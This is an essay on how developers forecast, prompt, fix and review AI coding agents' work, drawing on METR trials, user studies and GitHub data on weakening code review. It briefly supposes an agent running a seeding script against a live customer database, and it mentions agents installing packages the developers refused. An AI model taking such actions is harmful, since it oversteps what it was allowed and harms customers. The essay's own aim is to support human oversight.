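| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a modest speedup, but both intervals include no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers' expectations affected which people and tasks entered the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

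An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she enters only the nine in the trial, the measured saving will be 10%. If she enters all ten, the total will fall from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%.

METR also reports problems whose effect on the results is less clear. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. The lower pay probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

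The argument that the estimate is too low depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt their judgement. TFD's (2026) blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found signs that they do know, to some extent. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had forecast would be much faster with AI, compared with 6% across the whole sample. The difference is small and comes from the same incomplete set of tasks, but it suggests that developers may be better at ranking tasks by how much AI will help than at estimating how much time it will save.

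### What people report in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about the effect of AI on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave a median answer of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

METR had expected the answers about speed to be higher, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but hardly matters to the project. In the invoice example, the developer might ask for the download in four file formats because the extra three are easy to add. If customers wanted only one, counting the hours "saved" on the other three would make her overrate the model.

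Working three times as fast means cutting time by 67%, far more than either trial measured. But the survey covered different people using later tools, and only about 2% of those METR emailed replied, so the difference between the figures doesn't give the size of the error. METR also has reasons to doubt the survey answers. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. METR also examined seven respondents who answered at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

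Working with AI may feel faster than it is partly because some of the delay comes after the coding is done. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A developer who judges speed by how quickly the code appeared will miss much of this extra time, especially if a colleague does the reviewing.

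METR's latest result is a November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants all had to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Its main lesson for a developer's forecasts is that experience with one model can be a poor guide to the next.

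### Judging your own results with AI

Experiments outside programming can measure self-assessment more directly, because the researchers know the right answers. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test and required them to prompt ChatGPT at least once for each problem. On average, participants solved 12.98 problems but thought they had solved 16.50. In an earlier study, 3,543 people working without AI solved an average of 9.45 of the same problems.

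Participants also misjudged the model. On average, they thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.74 of the problems by itself, but it solved 13.65. They thought they would have solved 11.61 without it, about two more than the people in the earlier study did. When choosing between prompting and working by hand, the difference between these errors matters more than their size. Someone who overrated both equally would still choose the better one, but these participants overrated the model by about twice as much as they overrated themselves.

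Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article about the research, attributes the overestimate to AI in its title. Fernandes and colleagues did find a larger bias in their first group than in the earlier study's participants. Their second experiment, with 452 people, included its own group without AI, and the raw scores there suggest a different reading:

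| Group | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Using ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by almost the same amount, so their estimates were no more accurate than those of people working without it. Both groups overestimated by nearly four problems, even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate estimates.

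In the first experiment, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation 0.21). That correlation is too weak to predict much about any one person, but it does not support the idea that technical knowledge protects against overconfidence.

The participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. If you took one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher rating about 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. If the same holds for programming, feeling sure about a piece of generated code would be weak evidence that it works.

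Learners in *Designing Against Deskilling*, an experiment with 704 people, predicted their scores on a six-item final test, and on average they underestimated them in all five conditions. Those who had no AI underestimated by 0.93 items and those who had AI without extra support by 0.53, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. This does not contradict the finding that people overestimate work they have just finished with AI, because predicting a later test score is a different judgment.

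Misjudging your own ability can also make you rely on the AI too much or too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence rejected AI advice they should have taken. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after they stopped using it. Koch warns that most of the direct evidence comes from logic problems, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers, and that researchers still need to repeat the work in coding.

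### Confidence and the choice to use an aid

Psychologists have studied this kind of choice with much simpler tasks, where they can calculate the best option. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. A few circles have to go to a different side, and people can either remember which ones or set a reminder by moving those circles next to the correct side in advance.

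In one version of the task, people earn more points for each circle they remember unaided than for each one they get right with a reminder. Suppose someone remembers 55% of the circles unaided and gets all of them right with reminders. If a correct answer earns 10 points from memory and 5 with a reminder, memory is better, because it earns 5.5 points per circle on average. If a correct answer with a reminder earns 6 points, reminders are better. The researchers measure each person's success with both methods on trials where the person can't choose between them, so they can tell whether that person later uses too many reminders or too few.

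Most people use too many reminders. They also tend to underestimate their memory, which would explain at least part of the excess. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* reports that less confident people set more reminders regardless of how well they performed, even when they had to think of the reminder strategy themselves.

Gilbert and colleagues also describe an experiment that deliberately changed people's confidence. For the same level of performance, the researchers told some participants that they had done excellent work and others that they had room for improvement. They also varied how hard the practice was. Praise and easy practice made people more confident but no more accurate, and as confidence rose, they relied less on reminders.

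Confidence explains only part of the bias. People who received both praise and easy practice became overconfident but still set too many reminders. Paying people for performance reduced the excess but did not eliminate it, which suggests that people also use aids to avoid mental effort. Habit matters too. People who had to use one method in a first phase tended to keep using it in the second, when they could choose.

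Much of this probably carries over to programming, but the direction of the bias may not. In a recent experiment with the circle task, *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, people got 96% of the circles right with reminders and 60% from memory. Their confidence closely matched their performance, so underconfidence is not a fixed trait even in this task. People doing the circle task mainly have to judge their own memory, since the reward is on the screen and reminders almost always work. A programmer has to judge her own ability, the model's ability and how long checking will take. She may also want the practice, which the rewards in the circle task don't account for.

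The finding most likely to transfer is that people's beliefs about their ability affect their choice of method, even when those beliefs are wrong. A developer who thinks she is bad at date formats will probably prompt for them whether or not she is. The effect of habit probably transfers too, so someone who has prompted all morning is likely to prompt for a two-minute label change without considering whether to edit it by hand.

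### Keeping a forecast log

A developer can check her calibration with a text file. Before handing over each task, she writes down the model's name and the percentage chance that she will keep its first result without another prompt or any fix by hand. Afterwards, she records whether she did.

Writing the number down beforehand is important, since METR's developers still believed in a saving after the work had shown the opposite. Here is an invented log for ten tasks on the invoice page:

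| Task | Forecast | Right first time? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the button's label | 95% | Yes |
| Write tests for the download | 90% | Yes |
| Write the spreadsheet file | 90% | No, it lost leading zeros |
| Sort the invoices by date | 95% | Yes |
| Leave out cancelled invoices | 80% | No, it kept partly refunded ones |
| Check the customer's permission | 75% | No, it checked only the login |
| Rename a column | 95% | Yes |
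| Update the help page | 90% | Yes |
| Match dates to the customer's country | 70% | No, it swapped day and month |
| Show a message if there are no invoices | 70% | Yes |

Her forecasts average 85%, and six of the ten results were right first time, so she was overconfident by 25 percentage points.

With a 14-minute overhead, correcting her average success rate from 85% to 60% changes the choice only for jobs that take between about 16 and 23 minutes by hand. The 40-minute export function has a break-even success rate of 35%, so she should still prompt, but she can expect to save 10 minutes instead of 20. For a job that takes 20 minutes by hand, the break-even rate is 70%. She would expect to save 3 minutes by prompting at 85%, but to lose 2 at 60%.

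The individual entries are more informative than the average. On the six tasks where she was at least 90% sure, her average forecast was 92.5%, and five results were right. On the other four, her average was about 74%, and only one was right. If the model's real success rate on such tasks is 25%, handing over a 40-minute task with the same overhead would take 44 minutes on average, slightly longer than writing the code herself. So she ranks tasks fairly well, but she should treat "about 75% sure" as a warning. Three of the four failures across all ten tasks also involved work that depended on the company's own rules or customers, and the developers surveyed by Huang and colleagues often preferred not to use agents for such work.

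Ten tasks are too few to be sure of any of this. If the model's real success rate had been 85% on every task, she would still have seen four or more failures about one time in 20. Six successes in ten tasks are consistent with a true rate of about 31% to 83%. With 24 successes in 40 tasks, the range would narrow to about 45% to 74%. The split into easier and harder tasks is even less certain, because it depends on four results and she noticed it only after looking at the log.

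The log so far tests her forecasts of the model's success but not her forecasts of time. To test those too, she can write down how many minutes she expects a job to take each way, then record the active minutes it took. When the two estimates are close, she could borrow METR's method and toss a coin to choose, since she loses little when neither choice looks much better. She won't learn her average speedup this way in any reasonable time, since METR's interval was still 37 points wide after 246 tasks. But she could find out fairly soon whether the jobs she does by hand usually take longer than she expects.

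The evidence for keeping such a log is indirect. Koch cites research in which people with better-calibrated confidence in themselves relied on AI more sensibly, and the reminder experiments show that feedback can change which method people choose. In those experiments, the wording of the feedback could change that choice without any change in accuracy, which is a reason to record numbers and outcomes rather than a general impression of the week.

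She should start a new page when she changes models, because the old success rate may no longer apply. She also needs to correct old entries. If a customer reports three weeks later that the sorted list puts undated invoices at the top, the sorting task was not right first time, and her success rate falls to 50%.

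## Accepting the output, prompting again or fixing it by hand

Suppose the developer has handed the spreadsheet export to an agent, which changes four files. The test file she downloads opens correctly, but the day and month are swapped, so an invoice from 3 April is dated 4 March. If she needed the file only for tomorrow's demonstration, she might accept the changes anyway. Otherwise she can describe the fault in a new prompt, correct the code by hand, or discard the changes.

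### Where the choice comes in the work

*The Work Behind Delegation* treats this choice as one part of how developers supervise agents. The researchers watched 19 developers, all with at least three years' experience, spend about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, using their usual agents. The developers thought aloud as they worked and then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers used the results to revise Thomas Sheridan's older framework for how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots.

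The revised version has seven stages. In Plan, the developer sets out the job's goal and limits, usually in words the agent can act on directly. While the agent runs, she is in Monitor if she watches its progress and in Wait if she does something else. If she finds a fault in Review, she moves to either Teach (a new prompt) or Manual Fix. In the optional last stage, Update Assets, she records a lesson in a file that will guide the agent on later jobs.

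After Teach, the agent runs again, so the developer returns to Monitor or Wait and then to Review. Manual Fix leads straight back to Review. If she changes the one line that formats the dates herself, she already knows what is different, but if she prompts, the agent may alter other lines too, and she has to review its work again. Developers who saw a fundamental problem during a run stopped the agent and went back to Plan.

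The participants had seen Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided up their work. The framework only describes what developers do, and the researchers did not compare the results of prompting again with those of fixing by hand.

### Why developers take over

The 19 developers fixed code by hand when the change was simple, when they could make it faster themselves, or when they expected further prompting to be inefficient. One developer could have left a change to the agent but said "it was faster for me, so I just changed it by myself." The researchers then applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026 and found similar reasons. One person made "surgical edits" when typing the prompt would have taken longer than the change. Another found coding by hand "mentally much less taxing" than asking repeatedly for the same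 outcome.

Developers who prompted again sometimes blamed their own instructions. One said that most corrections were needed because they had left something out, and that the agent usually fixed a plain bug once they pointed it out. In the date problem, if the developer never mentioned which country the customers live in, the agent had to guess, and a prompt that supplies the country has a good chance of working. If her first prompt already asked for the day to come first, repeating the request is much less likely to work.

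Some developers write difficult parts themselves, whether or not that is quicker, to keep an understanding of the code that they expect to need later. One Reddit user still coded the "tricky architectural decisions" by hand because doing so forced them to understand what the agent was building. Another periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head."

Developers may also prompt because of work they expect to do later. Of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed, nine checked every change the agent made, and all nine were working in their own field of expertise. Five of them made revisions by prompting, including one who wanted to "keep everything in the chat context." The other four edited by hand, including one who hoped to save time by not having to explain everything again later. Both reasons are sensible. An agent that rereads the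 file will find a hand edit but may not find the reason for it, so a developer who edits by hand can probably get most of both benefits by explaining the change in her next prompt.

*Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) examines the same decision among people who had set out to avoid it. It analyses about eight and a half hours of YouTube and Twitch video in which four programmers vibe coded while thinking aloud. Three of the four still edited code by hand at times. One began asking the AI for a change, then saw that it needed only one line and typed it. Another accepted code that was close to what she wanted and adjusted it herself. She also sometimes stopped the AI mid-run because she had found the right place in the code first. The third deleted unneeded buttons and corrected a version number.

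Errors were another common reason to take over. The programmers read the error messages and formed a theory about the cause. Sometimes they then fixed the code themselves, and sometimes they left the repair to the model, with a prompt as specific as "pick the repo_ID from the URL." The fourth programmer, who was making an animated diagram, relied almost entirely on new prompts. When an error appeared, he said he would not try to fix it himself, because vibe coding as Karpathy described it meant leaving that to the AI. He was happy to finish about 80% of the way to what he had wanted.

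The videos show four people performing for an audience in early 2025, using models that are now old. They are good evidence that these reasons exist, but they can't show how common each one is. Sarkar and Drosos also saw one programmer switch between prompting and editing with no clear criteria, so people may choose less systematically than their stated reasons suggest.

### How often people fix code by hand

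*The Work Behind Delegation* first sorted 1,114 quotations from 30 of its Reddit threads by stage. Only 40 concerned Manual Fix, while 127 concerned Teach and 366 concerned Review.

These counts do not show that developers prompt three times as often as they fix by hand. The researchers chose the threads with the most information about supervising agents, and 96 of the 102 came from two forums devoted to particular agents. People also have little reason to post about changing one line. They probably write about what they find interesting or clever, such as a file of lessons for the agent. That would explain why Update Assets, an optional step that developers do not take after every task, had 230 quotations, nearly twice as many as Teach.

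*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session and records whether the agent or the person wrote each line. Users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The researchers used an AI model to label the prompts, so that figure is approximate.

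They also found that about 59% of the lines the agents wrote survived into a commit, a version the developer saves to the project's history. Agents rewrote 8% of the lines, typically after the user had pushed back, and users deleted 30%. That leaves just under 3%, which users overwrote by hand.

Agents therefore rewrote about three times as many lines as users did. But a hand fix may change one line where an agent would replace a whole function, so developers could fix code by hand as often as they prompt and still overwrite far fewer lines. The largest figure is for deletion. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions and found that 92 of the deleted passages had not reappeared in the commit in any form. Unsatisfactory code often seems to be left out.

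Sessions in which both the person and the agent wrote committed code took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote virtually everything. These times exclude any coding people did before or after the session, which makes the mixed sessions look faster than they were, so the difference doesn't necessarily favor mixing the two methods. The developers were also early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, the line counts come from less than half of the sessions, and the dataset may be missing sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work.

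### What students did after a failed run

*Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks* (Pădurean, Denny and colleagues, 2025) reports on 13,305 recorded interactions by 355 students in an introductory Python course at the University of Auckland. The students had three days to solve up to nine problems, shown as pictures of inputs and outputs. They could prompt GPT-4o mini, edit its latest code by hand, and run the code against hidden tests.

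Most students prompted first and ran what came back. Many sessions ended there because the code passed. When it failed, students most often sent another message, but many edited and reran the code in short loops. Most of these edits changed a single line. The professionals described a similar approach, in which they prompted for the first version and then fixed the last detail by hand.

Students edited code by hand more often on harder problems. They did so in about 16% of sessions on the basic problems, 26% on the advanced ones, and 28% on those that required several functions or classes. The harder problems were optional, so keener students may have chosen them, but the trend was the same among the 52 students who tried all three levels. The size of the edits hardly changed with difficulty.

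Pădurean and colleagues grouped the students by skill, measured by their average score on three supervised programming tests taken without AI. On the basic problems, the stronger group edited by hand in 9.6% of sessions and the weaker group in 21.5%. The stronger students also needed fewer messages to reach a working solution. They may have written better prompts and so had fewer failures to repair. The percentages are shares of all sessions, so they don't show which group was more likely to edit after a run failed.

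When the researchers asked which combination worked best, 45% of the students who answered chose an equal mix of prompting and editing. Yet most sessions contained no hand edits, whatever the difficulty. Part of the gap may come from the logging, which left out edits that a student neither ran nor sent to the model. Students may also have a better memory of problems where they had to edit the code than of those where the first prompt worked.

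These results don't show that the students chose well, because the researchers did not compare students who could edit the code with students who could not. GPT-4o mini was also a small model, and current models would solve most of these exercises on the first attempt.

### Whether one more prompt is worth it

The developer can make a rough calculation for the date fault, again with invented times. Suppose finding the line, changing it and checking the result takes 7 minutes by hand. A prompt round takes 6.5 minutes: 1.5 to describe the fault, 1 to wait and 4 to review the new version. If the prompt fails, she undoes the change and fixes the code by hand.

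The break-even rule also applies here, with the repair in place of the whole task. Prompting again saves time on average only if its chance of success exceeds 6.5/7, or 93%. If she could review the new version in 1 minute, the round would take 3.5 minutes and the threshold would fall to 50%. That might be realistic if the agent changed only one line and a test covered the dates. Most of the time in another round in this example goes to the second review, so a faster model would barely affect the choice. Cutting the wait to zero would lower the threshold only to 79%.

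Finding the fault often takes much of the time in a hand fix. Suppose 5 of the 7 minutes go to finding the line and 2 to changing and checking it. Once she has found the line, she needs only 2 more minutes, which is less than even a 3.5-minute round of prompting. So if she already knows the cause of a small fault, she should usually fix it herself.

The threshold is lower for large repairs. If the same mistake appears in a dozen places and correcting them all by hand would take 20 minutes, the threshold for a 6.5-minute round is 33%. In that case it makes sense for the programmer to find the cause herself and have the model make the changes, as one of the programmers in the videos did.

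### When to stop prompting

If she prompts and the dates are still wrong, the next prompt is less likely to work.

Imagine 100 faults like hers, of which 50 are easy for the model, with an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and 50 are hard, with a 10% chance. The first prompt fixes 40 of the easy faults and 5 of the hard ones, so its chance of success is 45%. That leaves 10 easy faults and 45 hard ones. A second prompt fixes 8 of the easy ones and 4.5 of the hard ones on average, or 23% of what remains. After two failures, only 2 easy faults and about 40 hard ones are left, so a third prompt has a 13% chance. The chance falls because the earlier prompts have already fixed most of the easy faults, not because the model has become worse at either kind.

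In general, let q be the share of easy faults, and let a and b be the model's chances of fixing an easy and a hard fault on one attempt. After n failures, the chance that the next prompt works is

pₙ = [q(1 − a)ⁿa + (1 − q)(1 − b)ⁿb] / [q(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If a prompt round takes c minutes and the hand fix takes F minutes, prompting again is worthwhile only while pₙ, the chance that the next prompt works, is greater than c/F. The developer needs to look only one prompt ahead because this chance falls with every failure, so if the next prompt isn't worth sending, later ones aren't either.

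The table shows how long the hand fix has to take before another prompt saves time, using the invented chances above.

| Failed prompts so far | Chance that the next one works | Hand fix, in prompt rounds | Hand fix, if a round takes 3.5 minutes | Hand fix, if a round takes 6.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | over 2.2 | over 8 minutes | over 14 minutes |
| One | 23% | over 4.4 | over 15 minutes | over 29 minutes |
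| Two | 13% | over 7.5 | over 26 minutes | over 49 minutes |

By this table, she should never have prompted for a 7-minute fix unless she had reason to think the fault was easy. For a 20-minute fix with 3.5-minute rounds, she should prompt up to twice and then take over, which takes 13.9 minutes on average. Prompting until the model succeeds takes 5.6 rounds on average, or 19.7 minutes, which is barely faster than fixing it by hand. Most of that time goes on the hard faults, which take ten rounds each.

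The rule rightly leaves out the time she has already spent, because another prompt can't recover it. Three failed prompts are still a reason to expect a fourth to fail.

### What the stopping rule assumes

The rule depends on the mixture of faults, which nobody has measured for ordinary programming. With a better model, 90 of the 100 faults might be easy. The first prompt would then have a 73% chance of working, the second 57% and the third 32%, and a third prompt would be worth sending whenever the hand fix took more than about three rounds. A developer could instead log how often her second prompts work and use that figure.

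In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) tested 18 models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and gave each model further attempts to debug code that failed. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. Current agents probably don't lose effectiveness at the same rate, because the models tested are old. The problems are also much smaller than an invoice export, and the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 94% of them at the first attempt and all of them within about two.

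The rule also treats every prompt as equally informative. That is roughly right if the developer only rewords the same request. But if the failure shows her that she forgot to mention the country, adding it may raise the next prompt's chance of success. She can therefore ask what new information the next prompt would give the model. If there is none, the falling chances in the table are the better guide.

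A developer who doesn't know why her last prompt failed needs to understand the code, and how she writes the next prompt may help. Tang, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification*, had 15 developers change existing code by stating what they wanted or by editing a model-generated summary of the code. Developers succeeded on 93% of the subtasks where they only edited summaries and 84% of those where they only gave instructions. They chose the method themselves, so the difference may reflect which subtasks they used each one for. But several said that editing the summary forced them to understand the code first.

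A failed prompt can do damage because earlier attempts can influence later ones. Sarkar and Drosos call this "context momentum" and describe a programmer building an exchange-rate app. He asked for historical rates, wanting a range of dates, but accepted a page that looked up a single date. When he later asked explicitly for a range elsewhere in the app, the new code still fetched only one date, and he blamed the earlier version. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, a developer on Reddit similarly described an agent that "starts building on its own previous assumptions" over successive fixes. Baumann and colleagues describe a session in which an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections.

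If failed attempts leave extra code behind, the hand fix also takes longer, so she should stop prompting sooner than the rule suggests. She can avoid some of this by undoing each failed change before trying again. Occasionally, the agent's failed attempt shortens the hand fix by showing her where the dates are handled.

Starting a new conversation is an option between prompting again and taking over. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Adnan and Kuhn tested restarts on nine models by clearing the conversation partway through and giving the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. Each model did better with at least one of the two restart times they tried. The biggest gain was from 73% to 82% of problems solved, though two models did slightly worse with the earlier restart. The old conversation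 was probably part of the trouble, since clearing it should not have helped if the remaining problems were simply too hard. A restart makes most sense when the developer believes the model could do the job but is stuck on a wrong idea. She then has to explain the task again, which makes the round longer and raises the threshold.

The rule also counts attempts that the developer sees. A current agent may run the tests, find a failure and repair it several times before it returns anything. The remaining faults are those its own checks missed, such as a date format that is valid but wrong for the customer. Asking the agent to check again is unlikely to help, because nothing in the code or the tests shows which format the customers expect. One sentence stating the right format might fix the fault at once.

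## Reviewing closely enough to keep control of the code

Stopping at the right moment helps only if the developer can then take over. She can correct the swapped day and month by hand in 7 minutes because she can find the line that formats the dates and knows what else uses it. If she had accepted the agent's four files unread, the same repair might take an hour. The prompt round needs a 93% chance of success to beat a 7-minute repair but only an 11% chance to beat an hour-long one, so she would keep prompting even when prompts rarely worked. Control-preserving review keeps repairs by hand short enough to be a real alternative to prompting, because the developer understands the code she accepts.

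Even small changes can be hard without that understanding. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, quote a developer who wanted to change something like a font size but first spent "quite a bit of time" working out the code, because an agent had written it.

### Plans, small steps and reading every change

Huang and colleagues watched 13 professionals, who began controlling the code before the agent wrote any. The 11 who were adding features all decided the design. Of these, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

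Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across the group, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer, who wanted users to score annotations with the number keys, listed the steps (extend the data type, listen for the keys, draw the scores on the page) and told the agent to do only the first. Working this way takes more prompts, but each diff is short enough to read, and the developer can catch a misunderstanding before other code depends on it.

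Nine developers read every change. Most of them also ran the program or its tests, and one had the agent write tests for each change. All nine were doing familiar work, although by the paper's description of the tasks, one was working outside their field. Because they had already read the changes, they could choose freely between prompting for revisions and editing by hand.

Three developers on unfamiliar tasks worked differently. They stated the requirements, let the agent lead, and did not necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's behavior. Two refused extra software packages that the agent tried to install, and the third used a debugger, which steps through a running program, to trace code that wasn't working correctly. All three had the agent make the revisions. This is consistent with the idea that developers who haven't read the code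 must keep prompting because they don't understand it well enough to take over. But three cases can't prove that, and unfamiliarity with the tasks could explain both the light reading and the reliance on the agent.

The last of the 13 was also working with unfamiliar code. He wrote the changes himself while the agent explained how the system fitted together, which is a good option for someone who will need to know the code later.

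These sessions probably show developers at their most careful. Each lasted 45 minutes, with researchers watching and asking questions, and nobody had a backlog of other changes waiting.

### Oversight before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee agents in everyday work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. The researchers sorted the developers' oversight into four forms by when it happens.

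The first form, a priori control, comes before any prompt. Developers set permissions, list things the agent may never delete, and keep a file of standing instructions about the project. Next is co-planning, in which the developer and the agent draft a plan and split the job into pieces the developer can test separately. One interviewee sometimes writes the central piece of code by hand at this point and leaves the rest to the agent, combining editing and prompting before there is any output to judge. During the run, developers can do real-time monitoring by reading the agent's log and interrupting it. The interviewees rarely did this, probably because their small tasks finished quickly. After the run comes post hoc review, which the interviewees talked about most.

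They described two difficulties with reviewing afterwards. The first was distance from the code, which one of them compared to reading someone else's handwriting, since people read their own faster. The second was having to review again after every new prompt. A developer can reduce this work by committing the version she has accepted before she prompts again, so that the next diff shows only the new changes. She still has to consider whether those changes break the unchanged code.

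To cope, the interviewees had adopted four shortcuts:

- They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the function names, the agent's reasoning or its summary.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can inspect. Relying on tests is reasonable for the behavior the tests cover. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is much harder to defend, because developers then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One interviewee had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, while admitting to being no judge of Go. Reading every line did not give the developer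 control of the code, because they could not have said what a wrong line looked like.

### Unread code and unread actions

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write. Just over half found large changes across many files hard to review, and about as many found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They were applying the break-even rule after the quicker option was already gone.

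A developer who reads code carefully may still pay too little attention to what the agent does. Suppose the agent asks to run a script that fills a database with sample invoices so that it can test the download. If the script connects to the live database, real customers will see invoices for things they never bought, and the diff will show nothing unusual. The developer can go back to a diff, which shows changes already made, but to answer a permission request she has to predict what a command will do, often while she is thinking about something else.

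About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one of seven types of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who had not (43%).

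The 61% figure is less worrying than it sounds because it includes developers who let only one type of action through unchecked, which may be sensible for internet searches, for example. Still, respondents who inspected diffs were more careful with four of the more dangerous types, including destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets, so reviewing code and checking actions are partly related habits. Only 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents had done, so most would have trouble checking later.

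### Whether agents make reviewers careless

Much of the evidence on how reviewing changes over time comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before they join a project's main code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

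Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for this is habituation, where people inspect less after many uneventful approvals. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents improved during the period. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers stayed just as attentive.

Awan (2026) used the same collection of pull requests to compare 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Developers who adopted agents also tested slightly more and wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes.

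Awan's design is the better test of whether adopting agents causes looser reviewing, because it includes people who had no agent pull requests to get used to. But developers in the comparison group may have used chat assistants privately, so AI could still have caused part of the wider trend. The study also measures reviewing in general, so it doesn't rule out that people review agents' code in particular less closely.

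In other GitHub data, whether agents' changes get less review than people's depends on the comparison. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, the figure was 29% for agents' and 35% for people's. But humans alone reviewed only 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests, against 25% of the reviewed human ones, with AI reviewers involved in the rest.

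Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of accepted agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14%, the level for human changes, by early 2026. However, for 40% of agent changes, the developer who started the agent was the only person who examined them. The comparable figure for human changes was 21.5%. Whether agent changes appear to get independent review more or less often than human changes depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

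One company's records suggest that review can weaken without reviewers becoming careless, because the same amount of attention has to cover more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm that had set out to double its pull requests per engineer with AI. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number of approvals without a written comment doubled.

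AI-written changes at the firm drew about 9% more human comments than others, after allowing for author, month and size. This fits two smaller pieces of evidence. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code, and the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written change when they were unsure. The share of the firm's changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, though this measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

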